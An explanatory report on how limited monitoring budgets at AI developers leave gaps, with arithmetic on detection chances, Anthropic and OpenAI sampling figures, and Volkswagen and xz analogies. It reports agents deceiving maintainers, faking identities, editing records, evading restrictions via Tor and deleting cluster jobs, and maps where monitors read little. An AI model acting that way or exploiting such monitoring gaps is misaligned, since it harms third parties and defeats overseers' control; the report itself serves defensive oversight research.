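# Limited inspection budgets in automated AI monitoring, and how adversaries can exploit them

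## What is an inspection budget, and who might exploit it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It searches files, writes and runs code, browses the web and sometimes starts other agents to help. The companies that build the most capable models use agents heavily in their own engineering and research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had roughly 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. No staff could read everything those agents do, so developers leave most of the reading to other AI models. But having these models read everything carefully would take a great deal of computing power, and it could still produce more alerts than people have time to investigate.

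An inspection budget is the limited computing, time and human attention that a developer has for monitoring AI agents. Anyone who wants an agent to do harm unnoticed has a reason to learn where that budget goes.

### Transcripts and monitors

The transcript of an agent's session records the instructions the agent received, the reasoning it wrote while planning, the actions it took and their results. A long session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the units in which language models process text, each about three quarters of an English word. The harmful part, called the payload, may be a few lines in the middle of a day's legitimate work.

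A monitor is an AI model or program that reads an agent's work and flags what looks harmful. Developers now commonly use a language model, which may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The monitor typically receives the transcript and a description of what to look for, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If it returns a score, the developer must choose a threshold above which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful behavior but also raises more false alarms.

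Much of what a monitor looks for involves no malice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the UK government's AI Security Institute, names plain mistakes alongside unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The harder case is an agent that does its assigned job and something else as well. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype test built on that situation, in which monitors have to catch agents carrying out side tasks. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

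A blocking monitor judges an agent's action before it runs and can stop it. Offline monitoring, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* defines it, reviews actions after the agent has executed them. Anthropic listed the two as separate safeguards in an April 2026 risk assessment, and they fail in different ways. A blocking monitor has to decide quickly because the agent is waiting, often before anyone can see what the action will lead to. Offline monitoring can review the whole session, but the harm may already have happened by then.

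In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues, who recount the case, don't think blocking fully solves the problem either. Blocking monitors generally stop individual actions, so an agent can keep looking for a workaround at machine speed, and stricter blocking would probably slow down legitimate work.

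### Three limits

The most obvious limit is how much activity the monitors read, which depends on their coverage and sampling rate. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor is set up to see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that monitors can catch misbehaviour only in the traffic they cover. The sampling rate is the share of covered activity that the monitor actually reads, and it varies widely even within one company. In mid-2026, Anthropic's sampling rates ranged from 100% of one category of traffic to 0.02% of another, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of its offline monitoring.

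An inspection budget also covers how carefully each item is examined. The monitor can be a large or small model, reason at length or answer at once, and see the full exchange or only part of it. Of the two offline monitors in the same commentary, one read the prompt together with the agent's output and the other read only the output. A transcript counted as "read" in a company's statistics may have been examined thoroughly or only glanced at.

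Human review is the tightest limit. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise describes humans reviewing tens of cases a week when AI companies monitor their coding agents. Staff can't quickly increase the number they review. If a single incident set off 5,000 flags, reviewing them at 50 a week would take about two years, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could probably work faster in an emergency.

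The three limits also trade off against each other. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing and reads twice as many transcripts, it can use only half as much on each. And unless it hires more reviewers, the existing ones will have roughly twice as many flags to check in the same few hours.

### The chance of catching one harmful act

Take an invented company whose agents produce a million transcripts in some period, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, meaning how common harmful items are in everything that could be inspected, is then 0.1%. Monitoring covers half of all activity, and the monitor reads half of what it covers, so it reads a quarter of the total. If the harmful transcripts lie evenly across the company's work, they thin out like this:

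| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| All activity | | 1,000 |
| Monitoring covers it | 50% | 500 |
| The monitor reads it | 50% | 250 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 225 |
| Later filters keep it | 80% | 180 |
| A reviewer recognises it | 90% | 162 |

The 90% in the fourth row is the monitor's recall, the share it flags of the harmful items it reads. This figure excludes the 750 harmful transcripts that the monitor never read, so a company can truthfully report a recall of 90% and still miss most of the harm.

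The filters in the next row are there because of false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless items (its false positive rate). It has read almost 250,000 harmless transcripts, so it raises about 2,500 false alarms alongside its 225 correct flags, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. If harm were ten times rarer, fewer than one in a hundred of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

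The two rates should be reported together, since a monitor could have few false alarms simply because it misses more. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a paper on overseeing agents through long tasks, reports both for its monitors. The paper tested each monitor on 50 cases that warranted an alert and 50 that did not. An even split is a sensible way to measure the rates, but to estimate a reviewer's workload from them, a reader also needs the real base rate, which is the share of cases in actual use that warrant an alert.

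For a single harmful act, the table comes down to a product:

*chance of catching it = share read × recall × share the filters keep × share reviewers recognise*

*0.25 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16*

So the chance is about 16%, even though every stage after the first succeeds at least 80% of the time. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 18%, while reading everything, with the other stages unchanged, would raise it to 65%. The share read has the most room to improve because it is the smallest factor.

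Outsiders can't yet fill in this formula for a real company. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take) but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. The ratio of one flag in 2,000 can't replace that figure, because the filters are supposed to discard mostly false alarms. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this offers little reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying these shares would give roughly the product above. GovAI also asks for the time between an attack and its detection,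 which the product doesn't include.

The multiplication treats the stages as independent and applies the average rate at each stage to whatever arrives there. That may be reasonable for accidents, but an adversary can choose an act that is hard to catch at several stages at once. Suppose the monitor reads only 5% of the kind of work the act belongs to, and the act is subtle enough that the monitor would flag it 60% of the time and a reviewer would recognise it 60% of the time. With the same filters, the chance of catching it is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 1.4%. Even if the company's averages were all accurate, the estimate based on them would be eleven times too high for this act.

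A developer can avoid some of this by testing the whole chain at once. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers behind AI monitors. They also warn that such tests plausibly make detection look better than it is, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. A planted flaw is also informative only to the extent that it resembles what a real adversary would try.

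### Outside attackers and scheming models

An outside attacker is a person or group that turns someone else's AI agent to harmful use. They might use a stolen account or prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The commentary also relays an argument that large-scale hijacking by prompt injection is hard. Anyone who could do it reliably would already have a strong financial motive, because it would give them free computing, yet no significant operation of that kind has come to light. This is some evidence that mass hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker with one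 target would fail.

Such an attacker could know whatever the developer has published, which may include sampling rates. Attackers can also learn by trying things and seeing which accounts the developer shuts down. They normally can't see the monitor's instructions or its threshold.

The other adversary is the agent itself. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model would also be an insider, whose training data may include public descriptions of the monitoring and whose work may expose it to the company's internal documents and code. Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of search indexes and future training data.

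The kind of monitoring affects what either adversary can learn while working. When an action is blocked, the agent learns that something flagged it, but an offline monitor that finds nothing, or never checks the transcript, gives the agent no signal. No matter how much an adversary has read about the system, it can't predict which transcripts a properly random draw will select.

Scheming in deployment is, for now, mainly a risk that developers are preparing for. The clearest evidence that models can scheme comes from experiments. Apollo Research showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, placed tempting opportunities in four real codebases and gave models a goal that conflicted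 with their task. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the result reveals much more about what a model may do with such a goal than about whether ordinary training would produce one. Models that recognised the test usually behaved better, with some notable exceptions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news account of a December 2026 AISI report, reports that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

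Evidence from real use is less clear. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on the social network X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count grew 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The category is deliberately broad and includes agents that openly disobeyed an instruction as well as agents that concealed something. People also tend to post the sessions that surprised them, so the figure doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

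In late July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets online. Stokel-Walker covered the episode for *Scientific American* in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The agents were working on an assigned challenge, so their deception needn't point to any hidden long-term aim. Still, Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human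 knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The lack of any known catastrophe is only weak evidence against scheming if harmful acts are unlikely to be detected. At the invented company above, the checks would have missed a single harmful act by a model 84% of the time. Someone who started with a 10% suspicion that a model had committed exactly one such act, and then heard of no detection, should still hold a suspicion of about 8.5%.

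### Why a weaker model might do the monitoring

The best reader of a very capable agent's transcript may well be another copy of the same model, but if the agent is scheming, its copy may be scheming too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee or collude with them. The recall term in the product could then collapse when it matters most. Tests with synthetic attacks might not reveal this, because a colluding monitor has a strong incentive to do well on them.

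For this reason, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats trust as a claim that a developer must establish separately from coverage and capability. One way to establish it is to use a trusted model, one judged unlikely to scheme, often because it is too weak to scheme well. The idea comes from AI control research, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if the supervised model is working against them.

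A weaker model is often also cheaper to run, so the same budget can pay for more reading. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* presents small, specially trained monitors as a cost-effective alternative to prompting the largest models. But a monitor too weak to scheme may also be too weak to understand what it reads, so switching to a weaker monitor may increase the share read but lower recall.

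## What happens when the harm lies outside the part that is inspected?

An adversary who knows where inspectors look can get past even a capable and trustworthy monitor by keeping the inspected part clean and doing the damage elsewhere. Public examples involving AI agents are still few, though developers have begun to disclose incidents from their own internal use. Car regulators and software engineers have dealt with the problem for longer, and two of their best-documented cases are Volkswagen's diesel cars and the backdoor in the compression program xz. A more recent case at AISI involves AI agents, but it fits the pattern less well than it first seems to.

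### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators judged a car's exhaust mainly by a laboratory test that measured emissions while the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. A manufacturer had to show that a model met the standard before selling it, and test some cars again after production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ran its own tests, but only on a few dozen vehicles a year, some of them picked at random, according to Yacobucci's 2015 briefing for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

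Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harm health, at up to 40 times the legal standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 such cars were sold in the United States. Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

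Choosing cars at random didn't help EPA, because the software could recognise the kind of test that every chosen car went through. Testing many more cars in the same way would probably just have produced more passes. EPA inspected almost no ordinary driving, so the accuracy of the laboratory hardly mattered. Yacobucci notes that EPA had repeatedly found manufacturers using such "defeat devices" since the 1970s, and in 1973 had accused Volkswagen itself.

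The discovery came from a study with a different purpose. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The contract was worth about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) reported. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes through Californian cities, highways and hills. California's regulator tested two of the same cars in its laboratory. The table gives nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the US limit:

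| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Vehicle C (BMW) | Not part of the laboratory test | At or below 1, but about 10 in the hills |

The 2014 report did not name the makes. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, confirmed that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens.

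The result of a road test also depended on the route. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit, yet it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed. An inspector who had driven only those stretches might have passed it. A high reading didn't prove cheating, either. The BMW produced one in the hills, and nobody had accused BMW of using a defeat device when Yacobucci wrote. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. Its engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator in September 2015, nearly sixteen months after the researchers submitted their report.

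Diesels made up only 1% of vehicles on US roads, and Chris Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, said they hadn't been the agency's top priority, Fortune (2015) reported. He disputed that EPA would never have caught Volkswagen without outside help. He explained in the Associated Press' *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015) that European regulators were already looking into road emissions in 2012, and that EPA let them take the lead because diesels were half the cars there. That was a defensible way to spend a small budget, but the European system didn't expose the software either, even though the European Commission's research centre had reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011.

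A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, EPA sent manufacturers a letter telling them to expect extra tests under conditions that a car might meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). EPA kept the details secret, and Grundler said manufacturers "don't need to know" them, as Good Morning America reported. Secrecy makes a test harder to prepare for.

The European Union added a compulsory road test. According to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, emissions were measured without a limit from April 2016, and a limit applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory standard. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met it. Earlier diesels built to the same family of standards had averaged around 450 milligrams per kilometre on the road.

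The new test doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may optimise their cars for the conditions it does cover. The auditors suggest that testing in-use cars outside those conditions could reduce this risk. The reforms also allow independent third parties to run tests, although the cost may deter many of them.

### The xz backdoor

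XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. Reviewers can read every change to its source code in a public online repository. But the organisations that assemble Linux systems often build the program from a release package, which a maintainer prepares and uploads separately. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that such packages commonly differ slightly from the repository for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

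In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. It would have let anyone holding a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in. One necessary part of the backdoor was only in the release package, so a reviewer who read only the repository could not have seen it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes how the attacker kept most of the hostile code in the repository, disguised as test data. Reviewers could open those files but had little reason to treat them as part of the program.

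Jia Tan had also influenced who inspected the project and how. The account had contributed useful work since 2021, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, to move faster. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to approve changes. In 2023, Jia Tan asked Google's automated bug-finding service to stop checking a feature that the backdoor would later rely on. The service's staff approved the request quickly because it came from a recognised maintainer. The attacker had therefore created part of the gap in inspection, which did not happen in the diesel case.

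Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running performance tests when he noticed that remote logins were using too much computing power, according to Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024). An attempt that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund reported the backdoor to the security community on 29 March, about five weeks after the release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He wrote that he was not a security researcher, and that he had first suspected a problem in one Linux system's copy of the software. By the time of his report, the compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

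One widely discussed remedy is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into exactly the same program. Anyone can then repeat the build to check that the program people install came from the published source. But Lins and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the build starts from a compromised package, because every build would produce the same backdoored program. For the check to help, it has to start from the code that reviewers actually read.

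Inspecting a project's repository can miss harmful code if the software is built from a separately prepared package. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 packages that important server software on Debian, a major Linux system, depended on in 2024. Only ten used the source package that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For nine, the researchers couldn't establish where the code came from, and the rest relied on separately prepared packages or other channels. They suggest building directly from repositories, having hosting sites mark hand-uploaded packages as less trustworthy, and keeping public logs of every release so that an unauthorised one is easier to notice.

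Matching the package to the repository would have removed the part of xz that reviewers could not see, but it would not have made anyone examine the test data. *Build Code is Still Code* therefore proposes separating the stages of a build so that test files cannot affect the finished program, and reports that this would have blocked the xz backdoor. A project could then prevent this kind of harm without having someone read the test files.

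Other proposals concern people. Lins and colleagues recommend a second reviewer for important changes and better funding for maintainers so that they have time to review. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that companies using open-source software should contribute money or developers' time. EPA could write to every manufacturer and announce a new test, but XZ Utils had no equivalent agency. The maintainers of each project and each Linux system have to decide what to adopt.

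### AISI's cyber evaluations

In 122 runs in July 2026, AISI measured how well agents built on seven models could attack two simulated computer networks. The agents had internet access so they could download tools. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during a run, though its general security monitoring covered the systems they ran on.

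The harm was on the real internet, outside the simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs AISI carried out with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. However, most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the runs are not independent evidence of how often the model would behave this way.

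In that effort, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test. Noqta, a small technology site, reports that the agent presented the code as a bug fix, while AISI's own summary describes it only as malicious. The agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

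SC Media reported that Sinan Can Demir, who had looked at the contribution, warned the project's maintainer that it contained malware, and that the agent used a false identity to try to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code. At AISI, security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious contribution. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

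AISI then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated tools and expert readers, and found the 19 actions. The evidence had been in its records since each action took place, but nobody had been reading those records for this kind of behaviour while the agents were working.

AISI has since begun building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, along with tighter controls on internet access. It will also check more carefully that its tasks are solvable. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

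A follow-up study makes it harder to attribute the episode to one faulty setup. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave OpenAI models similar challenges in a fully simulated environment (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outside software projects more often than two earlier models did, and sometimes made harmless contributions before the malicious one, much as Jia Tan had. Telling the model more explicitly not to use the internet reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. The researchers think awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of these results, but they still conclude that monitoring and sandboxing (confining an agent to an isolated environment) are increasingly critical.

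### How far the pattern holds

In the Volkswagen and xz cases, an adversary could predict what inspectors would look at and routed the harm around it. Ordinary inspection then missed the harm, and someone with another purpose found it. AISI's case matches only some of this:

| | Volkswagen | xz | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the inspection predictable? | Yes, a fixed test | Largely, review of public source code | Yes at the software project; unclear at AISI |
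| Did the harm avoid it? | Yes | Partly | No at the project; yes at AISI |
| Who or what exposed it? | An outside road study | An engineer investigating a delay | An outsider's warning and a security alert |

The biggest mismatch is the software project, where the agent put its code exactly where a maintainer would review it. The review worked, with help from a member of the public. If the code did arrive as a bug fix, the difficulty was recognising something harmful among material that looked useful. That is a problem of recall, which wider coverage would not have solved. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several instances because it depended on human vigilance.

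AISI's own monitoring fits the pattern better, but it isn't clear that the agent was evading it. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task. It detected the agent because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on the site that hosted the project. A scheming model that had studied AISI's defences would presumably have avoided such a conspicuous tool. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can act harmfully where nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they choose those places deliberately.

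Harm can also end up outside the inspected part when no software is detecting the test. Between 2001 and 2016, new European cars' official carbon dioxide emissions fell by almost 31%, but their emissions on the road fell by only 9%, according to estimates cited by the European Court of Auditors. Some manufacturers had taken advantage of leeway in the laboratory procedure, such as in tyre pressure and brake adjustment. Similarly, a developer who keeps changing an AI agent until one fixed monitor stops flagging it could end up with an agent that behaves much as it did before.

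### The cases nobody has found

These three cases are a biased sample, because they include only harm that was discovered. All three left a side effect that someone could notice: dirty exhaust, a delay or unusual traffic. They don't show that hidden harm usually leaves such a trace, because harm that does is much more likely to be discovered.

Suppose there are 100 hidden harms. Twenty have a noticeable side effect, which gives each a 50% chance of being discovered. The other 80 have no noticeable side effect, and each has a 2% chance. On average, 10 harms from the first group and 1.6 from the second would be discovered. About 86% of the known cases would then have a noticeable side effect, although only 20% of all the harms do.

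Famous cases overrepresent failures of routine inspection because its successes get less attention. A maintainer who rejects a suspicious contribution rarely makes the news, and few people remember the EPA's 1998 defeat-device settlements with Honda and Ford. Famous cases therefore can't show how often routine inspection fails, but they do show that it can fail for years, as it did with Volkswagen.

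No one knows how many backdoors like the one in xz are still in place. Lins and colleagues argue that, in their expert judgement, the security community has to assume comparable attacks are under way elsewhere, including in closed-source software. Just Security makes the more modest point that relying on luck is not a sustainable strategy, since Freund's discovery depended on an engineer caring about a half-second delay.

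Searching again after a first discovery gives inspectors a better idea of what they missed. After the Volkswagen scandal, authorities in eight European countries retested diesel cars and found that almost all recent models exceeded the nitrogen oxide limits on the road, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. AISI staff found one run through the Tor alert, then found unsanctioned actions in nine more during the full review. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, but it can only audit those whose transcripts it kept. A developer that stores complete records can therefore still find harm in transcripts its monitors didn't read at the time.

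## How much of their AI agents' work do developers' monitors read?

When GovAI assessed offline monitoring, it knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about how they monitor their own agents. Their best-known figures measure different things. OpenAI's monitor covers more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, while Anthropic's monitors read everything in one category of traffic and one item in 5,000 in another. Neither company's figures cover what happens after a monitor raises a flag.

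### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has widened its monitoring during 2026. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed automatic offline monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, among its safeguards. In April, the company admitted in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had made errors in its monitoring processes, and said it hoped to improve coverage. It didn't think the errors posed a significant safety risk with the model it had then, but it considered the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models.

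The August report, which covers events up to 15 July, has the most detailed figures. The table is based on the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by a second blogger, thezvi (2026), reproduces a condensed version of Anthropic's description and gives the same rates.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
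| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges from the most common coding scaffolds in which a tool call might have a serious effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

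A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools and passes back the results. In the last row, the commentary applies the 0.02% to all other traffic, while thezvi applies it to all traffic. The difference is slight, because adding 0.02% would hardly change the higher rates. The "all" in the first row is not exact, because the monitors cover most of Anthropic's internal users but not every one.

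The rates are highest where an agent could do the most damage. For example, the 25% rate might apply to a coding agent's attempt to delete files, and the 0.02% rate to a plain-text answer.

Cost probably explains much of the remaining difference. At each step, a scaffold typically sends the model the whole session so far as its prompt, and the model adds a short output. If the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and the output is 500, the full exchange is about 200 times as long as the output, so a developer could check every output for roughly the price of checking one full exchange in 200. But an output-only monitor doesn't see what the agent was asked to do or what its earlier actions led to. Anthropic partly makes up for this by passing everything the output-only monitor flags to the monitor that reads full exchanges.

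The 25% rate also exposes more of the agents' work to the monitor than it suggests, because prompts repeat earlier material. If the monitor skips one step, it may still see that step in the prompt for a later one. With five more eligible steps in the session, the chance that it reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. This may be why, according to the commentary, roughly half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the full-exchange monitor at some point, even though it samples no category at more than 25%. However, a skipped step that reappears later is old material inside a long prompt, where a monitor may find it harder to notice.

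The monitors look for behaviour such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the assigned task, weakening Anthropic's security and making agents harder to observe. thezvi would add anything the monitor can't explain, because an unfamiliar problem may not fit a category written in advance.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

A second stage filters out common false alarms, summarises the remaining cases and passes the most concerning ones to Anthropic's researchers, who review about 50 a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. If it reduced the roughly 100,000 weekly flags that Pistillo and colleagues reported by the same factor, about 540 would remain, more than ten times what the researchers review.

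The filter also discards correct flags, and in two cases it discarded most of them. In the first section's hypothetical company, the filters kept 80% of correct flags, and the chance of catching a single harmful act was about 16%. If they kept only 50%, the chance would fall to about 10%.

How much these losses matter depends partly on whether the harm repeats. As thezvi summarises Anthropic's argument, a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan many times to succeed even once, so the monitors would probably catch it at some point. If the filter discards correct flags more or less at random, a repeated problem should eventually reach a person. thezvi accepts this but worries that the losses follow a pattern, in which case the filter could discard the same kind of harm every time. He also doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the milder misbehaviour developers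 already see and tolerate.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for flaws that reward cheating. In August, the company reported that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have. By spring 2026 it was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. These reviewers were under similar pressure to people who review agents' sessions, but they were judging training tasks, so their error rate may not carry over.

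### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. At the time, the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models, to read whole sessions, including everything the agent saw, its written reasoning and its actions. Less than 0.1% of traffic was not covered, mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. Having a strong model read nearly everything avoids the gaps that sampling leaves, but a monitor so similar to the agents might not report them.

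In its first five months, OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions to complete a task, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond the task.

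OpenAI's monitor raised one moderate alert for every 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. This rate alone doesn't show whether alerts are few because serious misbehaviour is rare, because the monitor misses some of it, or because OpenAI set a high bar for an alert.

OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed about 46 alerts a week, and Anthropic's researchers review about 50. The numbers are similar even though OpenAI's monitors read nearly all its coding traffic and Anthropic samples much of its own. This may be partly a coincidence, since people at OpenAI may also read less severe alerts. But it is consistent with expert reviewers' time limiting both systems, however much their monitors read.

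Later in the year, outside evaluators judged that OpenAI's monitoring was set up to cover between 75% and 94% of the agentic traffic from its strongest models, and 99.2% of the traffic from its internal Codex coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*).

The evaluators' lower estimate is consistent with OpenAI's March figure because OpenAI counted internal coding traffic, while the evaluators counted all agentic traffic from the strongest models. If coding made up 80% of that traffic, a monitor could cover 99.9% of coding and still cover only about 80% of the total.

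Neither OpenAI figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 25% either, because the OpenAI figures measure coverage, while Anthropic's 25% is a sampling rate within one category that its monitors already cover. A fair comparison would need the share of all agentic work that a monitor reads at each company, counted in the same unit, and would have to account for how much context the monitor gets.

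### The agent that deleted a cluster's jobs

Sampling rates apply only to traffic that monitoring covers. The commentary describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitoring didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs that people had started on the cluster).

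Anthropic discovered that an agent had deleted the jobs when it noticed they were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record of what the agent did. Raising the sampling rate from 0.2% to 100% would have made no difference, because there was no transcript to sample.

The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks. But as of the August report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

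Another gap lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic ran all traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on its models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had access and made roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could see an unusual number of flags and investigate.

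This gap concerned people's use of models rather than agents' work, and the outcome was different because Anthropic had kept transcripts. Anthropic searched them with another model, which flagged 62 transcripts that hadn't come from deliberate testing. It found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

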